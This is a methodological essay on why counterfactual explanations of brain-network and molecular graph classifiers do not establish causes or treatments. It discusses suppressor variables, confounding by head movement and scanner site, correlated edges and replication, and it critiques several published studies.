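The counterfactuals in this kind of work follow Wachter and colleagues' definition. A model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all others had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues stress that such statements describe only a system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who considers a person trustworthy for being a Capricorn. It may be true that this trust would vanish if the person had a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

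The method of Wachter and colleagues uses no causal model and treats the variables as independent of each other. For one woman in a diabetes dataset, they found that her predicted risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. Her doctor can't tell from this whether changing her insulin level would change her risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model may eventually help medical professionals choose an intervention.

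The philosopher James Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions. In Baron's version, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or its probability distribution) when all the other variables are held fixed at some value. Let the variables be the label and the 6,670 possible edges. Every edge that a finished search changed then qualifies as a cause of the label, because changing it back while keeping the rest of the counterfactual graph fixed changes the label.

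Baron asks what caused one particular output, and he holds the other variables at their actual values. On that reading, the two edges in the patient's explanation are together a cause of the autism label, and each edge alone is only what Baron calls part of a cause.

His definition of a part seems too generous, because it requires only that a factor isn't a cause on its own but is one together with others. An edge that has no effect on the classifier's output would qualify if someone changed it along with a pair that flips the label. The definition should also require that every member of the group is needed, which a finished search ensures.

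A classifier is a mathematical function, but we can still speak of causes because running it is a physical process in a computer, and the graph that someone submits affects the label that comes back. A counterfactual about mathematics alone can be true without being causal. Baron's example is that 13 would have had other factors if it had not been prime.

Woodward's definition also applies to claim 3, where X is a connection in someone's brain and Y is the condition, but the search never intervenes on either.

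*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs a causal equation, or a system of them, as well as counterfactual examples. For a graph classifier, this would be the rule that connects edges to labels. The two classifiers that paired edges p, q, r and s differently had identical edge counts, so their rules could not have been worked out from those counts.

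Judea Pearl's structural causal models make assumptions about the world explicit, with an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of other variables and background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations alone. A counterfactual about a particular person requires first inferring their background factors from what is known about them.

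The difference from Wachter's sense matters even with a single edge. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 200 have a condition, and that the edge is present in 60 of them and in 20 of the other 100. A classifier that returns 1 exactly when the edge is present is right for 140 people, or 70%. Searching for counterfactuals removes the edge from 80 graphs and adds it to the other 120.

Two causal models fit these data equally well. In the first, the condition affects the connection, raising the chance of an edge from 20% to 60%. In the second, the connection affects the condition, raising the chance of having the condition from 33% to 75%. (A third factor influencing both could also produce these data.) Claim 1 is true in both models, but claim 2 is true only in the first and claim 3 only in the second. Removing the connection from the 80 people who have it would help nobody in the first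 model. In the second, the expected number of them with the condition would fall from 60 to about 27.

The edge counts are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which model is right. Shmueli and colleagues explain that causal inference starts with a chosen "if", such as a treatment, and estimates the outcome, while counterfactual explanation starts with a desired prediction and looks for an "if" that produces it. They add that aggregating explanations across many people can help us learn more about the data and the model. Even when aggregated, though, these explanations describe predictions rather than outcomes.

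### From an edge count to a treatment

The tempting argument from a high count to a treatment goes like this:

1. The search often changes this edge.
2. So the classifier relies on it.
3. The classifier is accurate.
4. So the edge tracks the condition.
5. So the connection belongs to the mechanism of the condition.
6. So altering the connection would help.

Claim 1 is a version of premise 2. Claim 2 is one way to understand premise 5, and claim 3 is close to premise 6.

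| Step | Does it follow? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is an observation | Repeated searches and a comparison with random edits |
| 1 to 2 | Yes, if the search finished and "relies on" means affecting the label of at least one graph | For a stronger reading, the query experiments above |
| 3 | It is an empirical premise | Accuracy on new people, preferably scanned elsewhere |
| 2 and 3 to 4 | No | How often the edge occurs in new patients and controls |
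| 4 to 5 | No | Scans over time and comparisons that rule out other differences between the groups |
| 5 to 6 | No | A trial that alters the connection and measures symptoms |

Premise 3 is weak for the original classifiers. On the autism data, Contrast Subgraphs classified 77% of the children correctly and the other three classifiers only about two thirds, according to the appendix to *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*. Calling every child a control would be correct for 51%. Abrate and Bonchi also used cross-validation to choose the most accurate of several classification algorithms and settings. If the published accuracies come from the same cross-validation, they are probably somewhat too high.

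Even high accuracy wouldn't establish premise 4, because accuracy measures the classifier as a whole. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among 21 edges, and one of them votes for the wrong class because of chance differences in the training data. The other 20 could still make the classifier accurate. The search would treat all 21 votes alike, so the misleading edge could get as high a count as the others. An edge can also improve accuracy by cancelling noise in another edge without being related to the condition.

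The step to premise 5 often depends on the vagueness of "mechanism". A connection could help cause a condition, result from it, or compensate for it. All three might count as part of the mechanism, but weakening a connection that compensates for the condition could make the patient worse.

Premise 6 needs the most evidence. Even if a connection contributed to a condition early in childhood, altering it years later might not reverse the effects. There would also have to be a way to alter it. Functional connectivity is a correlation between two regions' activity, so an intervention has to act on whatever produces that activity, and this may change other edges too.

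### How the claims run together in print

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust multi-task feature selection with counterfactual explanation for schizophrenia identification*, use wording that fits all three claims. They trained classifiers on functional connectivity and searched for small changes that would switch a patient's label to healthy. They write that adjusting abnormal connectivity may shift patients' "predicted state" closer to that of healthy people, which is a version of claim 1. They also say that their method explains connectivity changes "caused by the disease" (claim 2) and helps identify "potential intervention targets" (claim 3). Their counterfactual experiments, however, tested only the classifier's response.

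Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who include six of the same researchers, go further in a later study, *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, where they describe their counterfactuals as "causal intervention examples". In one patient's data, they raised the connectivity between the left caudate and the right amygdala from −0.359 to 0.431 and lowered the connectivity between the left paracentral lobule and the left inferior occipital gyrus from 0.282 to −0.681. They write that slight adjustments like these can "bring the patient's condition close to that of a healthy individual". They then had a large language model turn the numbers into plain-language advice, including steps the patient could take to move into the healthy category.

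Only the classifier's input and its label changed. The adjustments don't look slight, either. If the values are ordinary correlations, which run from −1 to 1, the second change covers almost half the possible range. The small number of changes is also less impressive because, in two of the five datasets, the researchers had reduced 4,005 connectivity values to four before training the classifier, so no counterfactual could have changed more than four.

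The study's agreement with earlier research is partly circular. The language model also helped to select the connections, using its knowledge of schizophrenia. In the Taiwan dataset, this picked out a connection between the amygdala and the caudate that a standard method had missed. Yuan and colleagues consider this a success because earlier research had linked the connection to symptoms. But the language model may well have favoured the connection for that reason, so the match isn't independent evidence for premise 4 or 5.

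They are much more cautious in their discussion section, where they describe the method as an exploratory research tool and acknowledge that nobody has yet linked the recommendations to specific clinical interventions. They also say that the selected connections vary between datasets, so the method can't pinpoint the abnormal connection in an individual patient. This is hard to reconcile with advising individual patients.

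The same slide occurs in chemistry. Huang and colleagues describe aldehydes as "the key for combating AIDS" when discussing the graph that GCFExplainer found for four molecules in the AIDS data. Their evidence is the classifier's label for that graph and the earlier research on aldehydes and the HIV enzyme. The classifier was 97.8% accurate on test molecules, but those were real compounds, and it may be less accurate on graphs that the search has edited. Even if the new molecule proved active in a laboratory test, it might be too toxic to use as a drug.

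Huang and colleagues also give an example of a global rule, that any molecule with a carbonyl group needs a hydroxyl group to be non-mutagenic. They base it on a classifier that labels formaldehyde mutagenic and formic acid non-mutagenic. The rule is chemically false, because acetone has a carbonyl group and no hydroxyl group, yet isn't mutagenic in standard tests. It might still be true of the classifier, which one could check by querying the classifier on other molecules.

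Claim 3 is easier to test for molecules than for brains. A chemist can often make the altered molecule and measure its activity, but nobody can change one correlation in a patient's brain while keeping the rest fixed.

### Offering the results as hypotheses

The natural defence is that these results are only hypotheses. Abrate and Bonchi say they aim to give neuroscientists "insights and new hypotheses", and when they define the edge counters they claim only that an edge's presence or absence "seems to be important" for explaining the classifier's output. They write that their example patient "could have been classified" as typically developing, which is exactly what the experiment showed.

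This is a reasonable defence, because a hypothesis doesn't need to be proven before it is proposed. But a method for generating hypotheses should produce better ones than simpler methods do. One could test this by taking the top 20 edges from the counts and the top 20 from a plain comparison of patients and controls, and checking which list replicates better in a new sample. None of these papers reports such a test.

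The defence also limits how one can describe the results. One can write "changing these two values flips the classifier's label, so it may be worth testing whether this connection affects symptoms", but not "adjusting these two connections brings the patient closer to health". Adding "may" to the second sentence isn't enough, because the experiment didn't measure the patient's health. For the HIV example, one could write that the classifier predicts activity for a particular aldehyde and that a laboratory test could check the prediction.

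## Why an edge the classifier uses need not be a cause

A classifier can classify everyone correctly and still rely on an edge that has no connection with the diagnosis. Suppose that edge b is present in 20% of patients and 20% of controls. Among people without b, every patient has edge a and no control does. Among people with b, the reverse is true. The classifier returns 1 if exactly one of the two edges is present (a XOR b), so it never makes a mistake. With ten people in each class, the data look like this.

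| Group | Edge a | Edge b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without b | present | absent | 8 |
| Patients with b | absent | present | 2 |
| Controls without b | absent | absent | 8 |
| Controls with b | present | present | 2 |

Changing either edge alone flips the label of any of these graphs. If the search returns both counterfactuals for each person, the counters are as follows.

| Edge | C₀⁺ | C₀⁻ | C₁⁺ | C₁⁻ | Total |
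|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 20 |

Both edges have a total of 20. The classifier needs b, because a alone would give the right answer for only 16 of the 20 people. But two patients and two controls have b, so its presence alone doesn't help predict a person's diagnosis. Statisticians call an input like b a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the label but a classifier can use it to cancel noise in another input.

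C₀⁺ and C₁⁻ match for a (8 and 8) but not for b (8 and 2). This mismatch is a possible warning about b, but it arises only because b is rare in both classes. Dividing each count by the number of opportunities gives a rate of 1 in all four counters for both edges, so the rates do not distinguish a from b.

Comparing how often each edge occurs in the two groups is a better check. Edge a occurs in 80% of patients and 20% of controls, and b in 20% of each. But the equal rates for b don't prove that it is causally irrelevant. Half the people with b have a, and so do half the people without it. The data therefore also fit a model in which the two connections develop independently and anyone with exactly one of them develops the condition. In that case, changing b would cure all ten patients. If the condition and b instead jointly determine a, changing b in a patient's brain would also change a.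 The patient would still have the condition, and the classifier would still return 1.

### Suppressors in linear classifiers

Unlike b in the previous example, a linear suppressor doesn't add to all four counters. Suppose instead that there are two informative edges, a₁ and a₂, and that b again occurs in 20% of each group. A person has one informative edge if they have either the condition or b, two if they have both, and none otherwise. The classifier returns 1 if a₁ + a₂ − b is at least 1, and it is always right. A classifier that ignored b and returned 1 for anyone with a₁ or a₂ would be right for only 90% of people.

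Each class has ten people, two of whom have b. The single-edge counterfactuals add b to the eight patients who lack it and remove it from the two controls who have it, so C₁⁺ is 8, C₀⁻ is 2 and the other two counters are zero. After division by opportunities, both rates are 1. Although b is equally common in both classes, it passes every test of symmetry and looks like an ordinary edge that favours the control class. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that patients have too little of this connection. Symmetry between the classes therefore does not rule out suppressors.

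Neuroimaging researchers have known about this problem for over a decade. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives both channels weights of equal size. In another example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label and the other has 0.04. The best linear classifier's output reaches a correlation of 0.92, but only by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

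Their remedy is to calculate the covariance between each channel and the classifier's output instead of reading the weights. In the second example, this gives a ratio of 1 to 0, which correctly shows that only the first channel carries the signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the same correction to functional connections. For a black-box graph classifier, one can compare how often an edge occurs in the graphs the classifier puts in each class. This needs one query per graph, and b would score zero in both examples above.

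Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extended the analysis to counterfactuals. In their model, x₁ is the true label (−1 or 1) plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier's weights are in the ratio

1 : −c·s₁/s₂.

The shortest path to the decision boundary follows the weight vector, so for every unit of change in x₁, the nearest counterfactual changes x₂ by c·s₁/s₂ units. For the values that Wilming and colleagues plot (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), this is 1.01 units, so the counterfactual changes x₂, which is pure noise, slightly more than x₁, the informative feature.

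Editing x₂ alone changes the classifier's output, so x₂ does influence its decision. They go too far when they add that inferring this influence would be a mistake. The mistake would be to infer that x₂ has anything to do with the true label.

For the same reason, faithfulness tests don't detect suppressors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that removing a suppressor makes a classifier less accurate, so a method that ranks it highly appears faithful. An edge count for b would also pass a test that applies the top changes to new graphs, because changing b flips labels.

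They give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model has to adjust for age, so a counterfactual may include a change of age. They call it "irresponsible" to apply such recommendations to the disease itself.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular explanation methods performed poorly on its benchmark when suppressors were present. None of this work measures how many high-count edges in a real brain dataset are suppressors. Wilming and colleagues also left interactions between features for later work. These interactions matter because, as in the XOR example, an edge can be unrelated to the diagnosis on its own and still be a cause in combination with another.

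### Movement, scanners and age

An edge can also be more common in patients for reasons unrelated to how their brains are connected. One possible reason is a confounder, a factor that affects both the scan and the chance of being in the patient group. Other factors, such as movement in the scanner, may partly result from the condition itself, but they can create misleading differences between the groups in much the same way.

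Pinheiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites*, analysed scans of 579 autistic people and 698 controls from the second phase of ABIDE, the collection that supplied the autism data. Median head movement between successive images was 0.101 mm in the autistic group and 0.081 mm in the controls. Autistic participants moved more at 12 of the 14 sites that scanned both groups. Older participants moved slightly less. Differences between sites accounted for about three quarters of the variation in signal-to-noise ratio.

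Even small movements can distort functional connectivity. Under common quality limits, 30.9% of the autistic participants and 18.5% of the controls moved too much. If an edge appeared in 60% of those participants' scans and 20% of the rest, it would appear in about 32% of autistic participants and 27% of controls, even if autism had no effect on the connection. That difference of five percentage points is small, but movement can affect many edges at once, and a classifier that adds up edges, as Contrast Subgraphs does, can combine many small differences.

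Discarding the worst scans can also skew the sample. With those limits, Pinheiro and colleagues would lose 179 autistic participants and 129 controls, and the autistic share would fall from 45% to 41%. The remaining autistic participants would be the ones who could keep still, and they may not be typical.

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, measured how much such factors affect a classifier's output. He trained a classifier on the functional connectivity of 866 people, 402 of them autistic, then calculated R², the share of variance two variables have in common, between the classifier's predictions and other variables. He repeated this after removing the effects of site or movement from the data, either by regression or with ComBat, a method for removing differences between batches of data.

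| Correction | R² with diagnosis | R² with site | R² with movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.169 | 0.111 |
| Site, by regression | 0.179 | 0.004 | – |
| Site, by ComBat | 0.170 | 0.050 | – |
| Movement, by regression | 0.098 | – | 0.002 |
| Movement, by ComBat | 0.111 | – | 0.002 |

Without correction, the predictions were more closely related to where people had been scanned than to whether they were autistic, though having many categories raises site's R² a little by chance. Regressing out site improved the predictions, so site had mostly been adding noise. A classifier trained on uncorrected data might use edges that identify the scanner to cancel that noise, and those edges would be suppressors. Regressing out movement made the predictions worse, perhaps because some of the classifier's success had come from detecting movement, or because the correction also removed real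 differences between the groups.

Spisak's test for this kind of bias measures whether the predictions depend on the confounder after accounting for the diagnosis. It repeatedly shuffles the confounder's values between people while preserving their relation to the diagnosis, and checks whether the real values predict the output better than the shuffled ones. The test detected bias from both site and movement before correction (p < 0.0001), and still detected bias from site after ComBat (p = 0.009).

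The same problem can arise with age. In data from 999 healthy adults, Spisak found that age group shared 1.1% of its variance with intelligence scores but 3.4% with a model's predictions of those scores. Restricting the autism data to children aged nine and under reduces differences due to age but doesn't eliminate them.

Abrate and Bonchi could have run Spisak's test on their classifiers, since it needs only the predictions, the diagnoses and the suspected confounder. Site is worth testing because the few children they mention individually have identifiers that name five different sites. But a sample of 101 is small for this test. In Spisak's simulations with 100 people, the test had a 75% to 98% chance of detecting a confounder that contributed about 12% of the variance in the predictions, and it could easily miss weaker bias.

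### Why nobody can change one edge alone

The search can edit one entry in a graph and leave the other 6,669 unchanged, but this can't happen in a brain. The correlations among three regions constrain each other, as the earlier example with two correlations of 0.9 showed, and each region's activity contributes to 115 possible edges.

Suppose a treatment strengthens the influence of region j on region i. If all the signals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a simple model of the change replaces x_i with x_i + k·x_j. The correlation between region i and any other region m then becomes

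r′_im = (r_im + k·r_jm) / √(1 + k² + 2k·r_ij).

With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.45 for drawing an edge, the correlations might change as follows.

| Pair | Correlation with j | Before | After | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 1 | 0.20 | 0.58 | appears |
| i and m | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 | appears |
| i and n | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | disappears |

The "Correlation with j" column gives r_jm for the second region in each pair. The treatment acted on one link and changed three edges. The link from i to m appears because m is closely correlated with j, and the link from i to n disappears because the new input dilutes the signal i and n shared. Even if the search had found that adding the edge between i and j flips a patient's label, we wouldn't know the label after treatment, because the other two changes might flip it back.

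Correlation also has no direction, since r_ij and r_ji are the same number. Region i may influence region j, j may influence i, or a third region may influence both. If the third region's correlation with each is 0.7 and nothing else links i and j, their correlation will be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That is enough for an edge at this threshold, even though neither i nor j affects the other. To weaken their correlation, a neuroscientist would have to act on the third region, which isn't part of the edge.

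### Classifier accuracy, and why the classifiers disagree

If a classifier barely predicts the diagnosis, even a faithful description of the classifier is poor evidence about what causes the diagnosis. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* reports the following accuracies in its appendix:

| Classifier | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast Subgraphs | 0.77 | 0.69 |
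| Autoencoders | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Graph2Vec | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Sub2Vec | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Always answering "control" | 0.515 | 0.635 |

With only 101 children in the autism data, an accuracy of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.75, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the last three. On the ADHD data, only Contrast Subgraphs clearly beats the constant answer.

That doesn't prove the other three learned nothing about ADHD. A classifier that correctly identified 95 of the 190 patients and 234 of the 330 controls would have an accuracy of 0.633, almost the same as one that labeled everyone a control. But unlike the constant answer, its answers would give some information about the diagnosis. We would need the accuracy for each group to tell these cases apart, and the appendix gives only the overall figures.

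Larger and more varied samples can be harder to classify. *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism* reports a best accuracy of 60.0% for 964 people from 16 sites. The 77% for Contrast Subgraphs isn't directly comparable, because that study's narrow age range may make the groups easier to separate. Still, the lower accuracy in the larger sample is a reason to test the smaller study's classifiers on other people before drawing conclusions about autism from them.

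The three heatmaps for autism, which highlighted deep grey matter, the frontal lobe and the cerebellum, are also hard to interpret causally. Autism might affect all three areas, with each classifier detecting a different part of the difference. It might affect one area whose activity is correlated with activity elsewhere, so a classifier could detect the effect in several places. One or more classifiers might instead have relied on movement, scanner differences or chance differences between 49 children and 52 others.

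So the disagreement doesn't rule out any of the three areas, but it shows that we can't infer where the condition is from a classifier's accuracy and heatmap, because the same inference would give three different answers from the same children. Picking the heatmap of the most accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, since a classifier can become more accurate by making better use of a confounder or a suppressor.

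A first step would be to check whether the classifiers give each child the same label. With accuracies of 0.77 and 0.68, Contrast Subgraphs and Autoencoders could disagree on anywhere from 9% to 55% of the children. Another simple test is to take the edits that flip a child's label under one classifier and try them on the other. If the edits often flip both labels, the classifiers have something in common that is hard to see in the heatmaps. If they rarely do better than random edits, the classifiers are probably using different information.

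### When earlier research agrees

Agreement with earlier neuroscience adds little support to Abrate and Bonchi's heatmaps, because researchers have reported differences in so many parts of the brain.

Suppose we divide the brain into ten areas, eight of which researchers have already linked to autism. A heatmap that highlights an area at random will match the literature 80% of the time. Say we begin with a 50% chance that a heatmap highlights an area that matters rather than a random one, and that any area that matters is among those already linked. A match raises the chance only to 56%. If researchers had linked just one area, a match would raise it to 91%. With eight linked areas, three random heatmaps would all match the literature about half the time.

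The number eight is an assumption, but a match is easy to find in this case. Besides deep grey matter and the cerebellum, Abrate and Bonchi name the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes as important for the typically developing class under Contrast Subgraphs. Together, the heatmaps highlight most of the brain's large divisions. For the cerebellum alone, they refer to "a plethora of studies".

The matches are also loose. The study they cite for deep grey matter is about the shape of the hippocampus and the size of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), neither of which measures functional connectivity. For the temporal lobe, they rely partly on a study of infants with tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disorder. These findings may be sound, but they don't show whether a particular connection is stronger or weaker in autistic children of about eight.

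A prediction that names one pair of areas and the direction of the difference would be much less likely to come true by chance. Ten areas give 55 pairs, counting connections within an area, and each difference can go in two directions, so there are 110 possible findings. If the literature firmly supported ten of them, a random finding would match only about 9% of the time. The test would be stronger still if the researchers wrote down those ten before looking at the heatmap.

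Earlier studies may also contain the same errors as the classifier. If autistic participants moved more in those studies too, the same spurious connections could appear in their results. *Extracting interpretable signatures of whole-brain dynamics through systematic comparison* reports that people with a diagnosis generally moved more than controls in both of its cohorts, only one of which was an autism cohort. Agreement with earlier work is better evidence when that work used a method that head movement affects differently, such as examining post-mortem tissue.

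Disagreement with experts is also weak evidence. Haufe and colleagues note that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the classifier has found a real pattern that nobody knew about. Wilming and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that a pathologist will look for familiar shapes in an importance map and ignore the rest. If neuroscientists choose which edges to examine based on what they expect, the method will tend to confirm what they already think, although it was meant to suggest something new.

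### Evidence that would support a causal claim

To show that an edge is related to the condition at all, one should compare how often it appears in patients and controls, then repeat the comparison within each site and among people who moved a similar amount. This would expose both the linear suppressor and the spurious edge in the movement example. It could miss an edge that matters only in combination with others, so promising pairs of edges are also worth checking.

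The classifier needs the same treatment. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* reports that head movement was correlated with how often its models misclassified a person. The study estimated the effect of movement on each connection in the training data, subtracted it, and used the same estimates to correct the test person's data. For unweighted graphs, this correction has to be made before thresholding, while the correlations are still continuous. One would then retrain the classifier and count the edge changes again. If an edge's count drops sharply, movement is a likely explanation. If the count stays high, an unmeasured confounder could still be responsible.

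The edges must also replicate in people whose data were not used to choose them. For example, *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism* selected connections in a large multi-site sample, using a threshold of p < 0.05 and correcting for site, age, sex and movement, then examined those connections in a separate cohort from Utah. A second cohort is essential with that threshold because, among 6,670 edges unrelated to autism, about 334 would pass by chance, but only about eight would pass again in the same direction.

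Replication can remove chance findings, but not confounders that the samples share. If autistic children also move more in the second sample, the effects of movement will appear there too. Replication and confounder control are therefore both needed, but even together they don't show whether the connection contributes to the condition or results from it. Scans from before the symptoms appear would help, because a difference that develops only afterwards can't have caused them.

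Another approach is to build causal assumptions into the counterfactuals themselves. Haufe and colleagues describe work by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, the problem of finding actions that would change a model's decision about someone. Instead of the nearest altered input, their method looks for the cheapest intervention:

A* = arg min cost(A), over all interventions A with f(x_A) = the desired label.

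Here x_A is the complete input after the intervention, including every knock-on effect that a causal model predicts. For the regions i, j, m and n above, it would include all three edges.

In the XOR example, suppose the condition and b jointly determine a. Intervening on b would also change a and leave the label as it was, so this method would never recommend changing b. It would recommend changing a, which flips the label. But this would not help the patient, because a is only a consequence of the condition. To find a treatment, the causal model has to include the condition, and the goal has to be to change it.

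The bigger obstacle is getting the causal model. According to Haufe and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues showed that recourse in general requires perfect knowledge of this model, which observational data can't supply. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge. Alfeo and colleagues mention another causal explanation method that requires a known causal graph. CLEAR, which generates counterfactual graphs, is meant to learn causal relations from the data using an additional variable. That might produce more realistic brain graphs. But there is no agreed causal model of 116 brain regions and autism, so any result would depend heavily on the assumptions behind it.

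Experiments can test such assumptions. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a magnetic field that alters activity in the tissue beneath it. A trial could randomly assign patients to real or sham stimulation of a region that the edge counts highlight, then measure connectivity and symptoms. The frontal lobe is a more practical target than deep grey matter because the field weakens quickly with depth.

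If symptoms improved more with real than with sham stimulation, that would be good evidence that the treatment works, but weaker evidence that it works by changing the edge, since stimulating one region can change many edges at once. Comparing several stimulation sites that affect the edge to different degrees would help, especially if symptoms improved only when the edge changed. If symptoms improved just as much when the edge didn't change, the treatment would still be useful, but probably not because of the edge.
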